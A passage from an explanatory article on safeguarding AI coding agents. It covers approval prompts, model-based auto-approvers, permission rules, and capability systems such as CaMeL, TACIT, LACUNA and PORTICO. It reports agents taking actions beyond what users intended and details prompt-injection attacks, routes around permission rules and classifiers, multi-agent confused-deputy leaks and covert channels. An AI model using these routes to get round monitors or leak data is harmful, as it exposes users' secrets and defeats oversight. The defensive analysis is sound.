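The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is the best evidence that frequent prompts wear people down.

The exact figures may not apply to ordinary use. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own files. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and clearly dangerous commands may be easier for a classifier to judge than ambiguous ones. Still, people would have to do far better on their own projects for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

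Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command and 43% had one allowing a whole programming language, which has much the same effect. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. Broad rules are common in either case, as they were in the instructions for Deno packages.

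Codex users previously faced a similar choice between approving actions frequently and giving Codex full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

With a powerbox, Ana would choose the file herself, whereas with an approval prompt she has to judge whether something the agent has chosen is safe.

### When a model approves the actions

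Automatic approvers replace most of these prompts with review by a second model, called a classifier. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit the project without review, while the classifier checks actions such as shell commands and web requests.

Codex has an optional equivalent that reviews only actions that would need approval, such as requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. The reviewer does not check harmful actions that those limits already allow.

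The approvers also receive different information:

| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Actions the agent has taken | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Results from tools, such as a file's contents | No | Yes |

Anthropic left the agent's messages out of the classifier's input so that they could not persuade it to approve something. It also left out tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. Without either, the classifier may be unable to trace where a value came from. If Ana asks the agent to "cancel my job" and it tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot check whether a search returned that number or the model made it up. Codex's reviewer can look at the search results, but this also exposes it to any hostile text in them.

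In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

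Anthropic later improved the classifier with artificial attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and says the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

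Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But Anthropic's latest models let through an average of only 0.09% without auto mode, so the Claude result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks and shows little about how much the classifier added. Codex did benefit from its reviewer, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

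### An allowed command can run other commands

A rule that allows a command records a permission, but the command's authority may be much greater. Many programming tools exist to run other programs:

| Command the user allows | What it can run |
|---|---|
| `python *` | Any Python program, including one the agent has just written |
| `npm test *` | Whatever the project defines as its tests |
| `devbox run *` | Any command that comes after it |
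| `git *` | Another program, if the agent uses certain options |

Someone who allows `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, may expect the agent to run the spell-checker's existing tests. But an agent that can edit the project can also change those tests, and the same command will then run whatever the agent wrote.

Rules that block a command can fail for a similar reason. A rule against `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, although both upload the project's changes. Claude Code recognises some variations by checking each part of a combined command separately and ignoring harmless prefixes such as `timeout 30`. But Anthropic says such a rule still "isn't a security boundary around the program". Blocking each known form of a command has the same drawback as pysandbox's attempt to block each dangerous route through Python.

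In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules that allow all shell commands or all code in a programming language, so those commands go to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete. OpenAI recommends allowing a precise command such as `cargo test` rather than every command starting with `python`, because broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". Even `cargo test` compiles and runs code from the project, which the agent can usually edit.

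A sandbox handles this better because it limits what a command and any programs it starts can reach, however the agent phrases the command. The protection ends if the user exempts a command from the sandbox. Anthropic warns against exempting a script that the agent can edit, since the agent could rewrite it and run it with the user's full access.

### Two permitted steps can leak a secret

Even if every rule works as intended, a series of permitted actions can do something the user would never have allowed. Suppose Ana lets her agent read both repositories and reply to public issues:

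| Step | Is it permitted? | Effect by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's details in the private repository | Yes | Nothing leaves the private repository for the public one |
| Reply to an issue in the public repository | Yes | A comment appears |
| Read the details, then include them in the reply | Yes, as two separate steps | The customer's details become public |

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that neither permission rules nor confirmations can strongly guarantee where information goes. A rule for reading can't take into account what the agent will do later. A rule for replying applies equally to a useful answer and a stolen secret, and a network filter can't distinguish them because both go to the same permitted host.

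Ana might spot the problem if she read the reply before approving it and recognised the details as private. Claude Code's classifier receives the reply but not the file the details came from. Codex's reviewer could compare the two, but only if posting the reply required approval. A search for matching text could miss the details if the model reworded them.

Putting the whole agent in a container would protect Ana's other files but would not solve this problem. Anthropic warns that an isolated agent with network access can still leak data it can read. Isolation also does not change what the agent sends to the model. Odersky and colleagues note that if another company runs the model, that company may receive the private data even when the agent never publishes it.

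A stricter rule, based on Abadi and Fournet's history-based rights, would bar the agent from posting publicly once it had read anything private. That would prevent this leak, but it would also stop the agent from posting a harmless answer after checking Ana's private notes.

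## Do capability designs restrict AI agents better?

Ana's agent could leak her customers' details by combining two steps she had allowed. Several research systems try to prevent this by having the model write a short program, or pick from a list of handles, while other software decides what that program or handle can reach. An attacker's text may still mislead the model, but it cannot change what the software allows.

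### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, calling the tools and storing their results in variables whose contents the privileged model does not see.

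If Ana asked for a summary of the latest issue, the plan might be:

```
issue   = read_issue("speller", "latest")
summary = quarantined("Summarise this bug report", issue)
show(summary)
```

The stranger's instructions reach only the quarantined model. They can make the summary wrong, but they cannot add a step that reads the private repository, because the privileged model wrote the plan without the issue in its input.

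A sound plan can still handle the wrong data. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example much like this one:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = quarantined("Extract Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Someone who can post in that channel might get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent would still take every step the user wanted, but it would send the message to the attacker.

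CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their labels and then allows or blocks the call. One policy could block messages to an address that came from untrusted text. Another could block a public post containing Ana's customer details, because the public is not among the permitted readers of those details.

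CaMeL calls these labels capabilities and defines them as "tags assigned to each individual value", as quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). They are not capabilities in the object-capability sense. A reference to a file object lets its holder read the file, whereas a CaMeL tag gives no one any power and only helps the interpreter decide when to refuse. The tags are more like the secrecy levels in Boebert's example.

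The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the information an agent's tools return. Its tasks cover banking, office work, Slack and travel. According to the figures that Odersky and colleagues reproduce, only one attack succeeded in about 1,900 trials with two models. The share of tasks completed varied far more. In the travel tasks, CaMeL completed 74.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

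*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some attacks in AgentDojo overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the user has asked the agent to pay. No agent can then complete the task, whatever its defence, so the benchmark can understate how useful a good defence is.

### Where CaMeL's protection runs out

The fixed plan limits what CaMeL can do. Untrusted text can determine which branch the interpreter follows, but only among branches already in the plan. If Ana asked the agent to fix whatever bug the latest issue described, the privileged model would have to plan the repair without knowing what the bug was.

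Nikolaou and colleagues criticize CaMeL for checking policies one tool call at a time while the plan runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. If the plan omits that approval, CaMeL may do a lot of work before the last step fails. Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that converts the plan into a model of its possible paths and checks every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and writes another plan. The check treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

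A more serious problem arises when one agent gives instructions to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents: a database agent, a messaging agent and a coordinator. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

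The database agent and the coordinator handled this text as untrusted data, which is how CaMeL is designed to work. But the coordinator then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as trusted and added the email to its plan. The messaging agent had become a confused deputy, although each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers ran the agents without data policies, but policies based on labels would probably have helped little, because the attacker's text had become a trusted instruction.

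Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on CaMeL, prove that, under a mild assumption, the weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to send untrusted values separately from instructions, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads them. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the remedy. The remedy made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

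CaMeL also trusts the user's own request. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker may trick a user into submitting a harmful prompt. They add that a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to its reader. For instance, the stranger's issue could lead to a summary that advises Ana to run a dangerous command herself.

### TACIT checks the program before it runs

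CaMeL follows data through a running program. TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues built, instead examines the program beforehand. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature called capture checking. With this feature on, the compiler records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. Here are two functions with their types:

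```
text => text.length          String -> Int
text => log.write(text)      String ->{log} Unit
```

A function that counts the letters in a text needs no capability, so the compiler treats it as pure. A function that writes to a log file has `log` in its type, so the compiler rejects it wherever the program requires a pure function. Capture checking makes the references inside a function visible in its type, whereas in E an object that receives a function cannot inspect them.

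TACIT uses these types to control how long the agent can use files. To open a file, the agent calls `requestFileSystem` with a folder name and a block of code. The block receives an object for the folder, and TACIT refuses paths outside that folder. The compiler rejects any block whose result could carry the object out. Unlike the malicious spell-checker, which kept its reference to the letter, the agent therefore cannot keep its access after the block ends, and no caretaker is needed between the agent and the folder.

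A second mechanism protects the contents of files that the user has marked as classified. When the agent reads one, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. It can change the text only with `map`, which accepts a pure function and wraps the result again. It can also send the text to a separate model that the user trusts, perhaps one on the user's own machine, and the answer also comes back wrapped.

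Suppose Ana has marked her customer file as classified. The compiler would accept this program:

```
val answer = requestFileSystem("/private") {
  val customers = readClassified("/private/customers.txt")
  chat("Who uses the Basque dictionary?", customers)
}
println(answer)
```

Ana sees the names in her terminal. The agent's own model, which runs in the cloud, sees only `Classified(****)`. The compiler would reject this one:

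```
requestFileSystem("/private") {
  val customers = readClassified("/private/customers.txt")
  customers.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

The function inside `map` receives the plain text and prints it where the cloud model could read it. Printing needs a capability, so the function is not pure. In the tests, an agent wrote nearly the same code to print a GitHub key, and the compiler rejected it for this reason.

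TACIT is less restrictive than a rule that bars an agent from posting once it has read anything private. The agent can still reply to a public issue if the reply does not depend on the classified text. But anything it computes from the customer file stays wrapped, even a harmless total, so Ana would have to release it herself.

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans, whereas a TACIT agent can read the stranger's issue and follow its instructions, but the code it writes as a result still has to pass the compiler. Odersky and colleagues argue that labels like CaMeL's disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, while a wrapped value never enters it in readable form.

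### Scala's safe mode

Capture checking works only if programs cannot hide capabilities from the compiler. The Scala compiler's safe mode therefore bans unchecked type conversions, reflection and several other features. It also allows only the parts of the standard library that the compiler's developers assume are safe. Joe-E restricts Java in much the same way.

The traditional object-capability model forbids global objects that give access to files or the screen. TACIT can allow them because the type of any function that uses one includes it. Programmers can then add protection to an existing program without passing every capability through a long chain of calls.

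Library authors can exempt their own code from safe mode if they have checked it by other means, so a mistake in that code could leak a secret. Researchers have proved capture checking's basic type system sound, using machine-checked proofs. Odersky and colleagues say that establishing safe mode's guarantees would require a further argument.

### What the tests of TACIT found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets openly or under a pretext. That made 131 trials for each model, which they ran with and without the wrapper:

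| Model | Trials without a leak, with `Classified` | Trials without a leak, with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

Ten of the 13 leaks came from the user's own requests. The planted attacks caused the other three, all with MiniMax, so Claude's results are weak evidence of how much the wrapper helps against prompt injection. The stronger argument for TACIT is its design, which gives the same protection whichever model writes the code. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves, and 131 trials don't replace an expert search for bugs in the compiler, which is how many of Java's flaws were found.

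Agents remained useful with the wrapper on. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, each more than it did with plain text. Claude's 83.3% with plain text may reflect the experiment's limits on time and turns.

Writing Scala did not seem to make agents worse at other work either. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8% of any model's programs in these tests, and those needed a second attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

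### LACUNA uses the surrounding code as the permission list

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, apply the same type system in a different way. A programmer leaves a gap in an ordinary program, and the model fills it with code when the program gets there:

```
def check(document: File^, dictionary: File^): List[String] =
  agent("List the misspelt words")
```

The compiler treats the model's code as if the programmer had written it in that spot. The code can use `document` and `dictionary` because those names are in scope (visible at that point). With capture checking and safe mode on, the code cannot open other files or use the network. The names in scope determine what the agent can do, as they did for the object-capability spell-checker.

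The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If it finds an error in the last line, the first line never runs, so a rejected attempt cannot leave a payment half made.

LACUNA was less successful on τ²-bench. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

They also ran LACUNA on AgentDojo and set its results beside the published ones for CaMeL and TACIT. Each row covers about 950 trials:

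| Model and system | Banking tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Slack tasks completed | Travel tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
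| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

All three designs stopped nearly every attack but often left the user's task unfinished. With o4-mini, CaMeL did much better than the other two on office and Slack tasks, so checking programs in advance has no clear advantage in usefulness.

The only successful attack recorded against TACIT was arguably a scoring error. The attacker had planted praise for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the hotel the attacker had praised as a successful attack.

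### PORTICO ends access when a subtask ends

A coding agent often needs a file for a few minutes but keeps access to it for hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that automatically withdraws this leftover access.

Someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists the agent's initial access, any further access the agent may request, and the events that end it. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and then has to change a related file:

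| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | The agent can edit `api.py` and run its test |
| The agent tries to read unrelated packaging notes | Refuse |
| The agent requests `serialization.py` | Issue temporary handles, because the contract allows this |
| The agent edits the file through a handle | Allow |
| The tests pass | Withdraw the handles |
| The agent tries an old handle again | Refuse |

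A handle works somewhat like a caretaker, except that the monitor revokes it automatically. In both cases, revocation cannot undo what the model has already read. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any model output reporting that the model has finished, since an attacker's text could have prompted that output.

To test this, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew access. Both did equally well until the subtask ended. PORTICO then rejected all 10 attempts to use old access, while the other system allowed all 10. In a separate test of file writes, PORTICO blocked all six attempts and the other system allowed all six.

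These tests are very small, and the outcome was almost certain because the systems differed only in the feature under test. They show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often old access leads to harm in practice. A simpler filter, which left more options visible to the model but checked each handle when it was used, also blocked all six writes.

PORTICO's protection made some tasks harder. On a set of coding tasks that often needed extra files, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. In tests on real software projects, it completed 31 of 42, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early and gave the agent no way to get it back.

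### The work of writing policies

All these designs depend on someone deciding in advance what the agent should be able to do:

| System | What people have to write |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | A policy function for each tool that needs one |
| TACIT | Typed versions of the tools, and a list of classified files |
| LACUNA | A surrounding program that exposes only what each step needs |
| PORTICO | A contract for each task |

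The initial programming may be manageable. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of code, and each customer-service domain took a few hundred more. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write the tool descriptions, which people would review before use. Keeping policies consistent may be harder. Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and contradictory rules.

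PORTICO imposes the greatest burden because its contracts must be written for specific tasks, though Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this takes. In the main tests, the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what Santos-Grueiro counted as a violation. The lack of violations therefore shows that PORTICO enforced its contracts. It does not show that the contracts were good, and PORTICO would still allow any excessive access that a contract granted.

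People who found Java's policy files too much trouble often granted every permission. People using capability designs for AI agents could do the same by marking nothing as classified or putting every tool in scope.

The model also has to write code that the system will accept, which weaker models may find difficult. On one set of τ²-bench tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for LACUNA. Rejecting code prevents it from doing harm, but also from doing any of the task. *CapLite* (2026) proposes a defence for small models that does not rely on them to write any part of the protection. For comparison, it also tested CaMeL's original interpreter and policies with a small model in both roles. By contrast, the results above for TACIT, LACUNA and PORTICO come from those systems' own designers.

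CaMeL's second model also adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, but they base this on the speed of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### Commands, side channels and permitted harm

A coding agent has to run compilers, tests and other programs. Like Deno, TACIT can limit which commands the agent starts but not what those commands do. The SWE-bench Lite result therefore shows that an agent can work through TACIT, but not that TACIT can contain everything a coding agent runs. PORTICO has a similar gap because it controls only actions that pass through its monitor.

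Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend using TACIT with a sandbox, which can contain such commands. Unlike the sandbox, TACIT can keep Ana's customers' details out of a permitted message, as long as the agent handles those details in Scala.

Covert channels also remain. Tallam and Miller describe a program that never sends a secret number but contacts a server that many times, so the server's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing leaks and other covert channels from TACIT's guarantees.

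Finally, these systems cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions its task needs. If Ana lets her agent reply to issues, it can post bad advice. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA does not stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing a capability the task needs.

Ana could require her own approval for actions that are hard to undo. Tallam and Miller propose this for CaMeL. Read-only actions on open data would go ahead after a basic check, while riskier ones would need confirmation. People might read these requests more carefully if they saw only a few each day, but Tallam and Miller did not test that.
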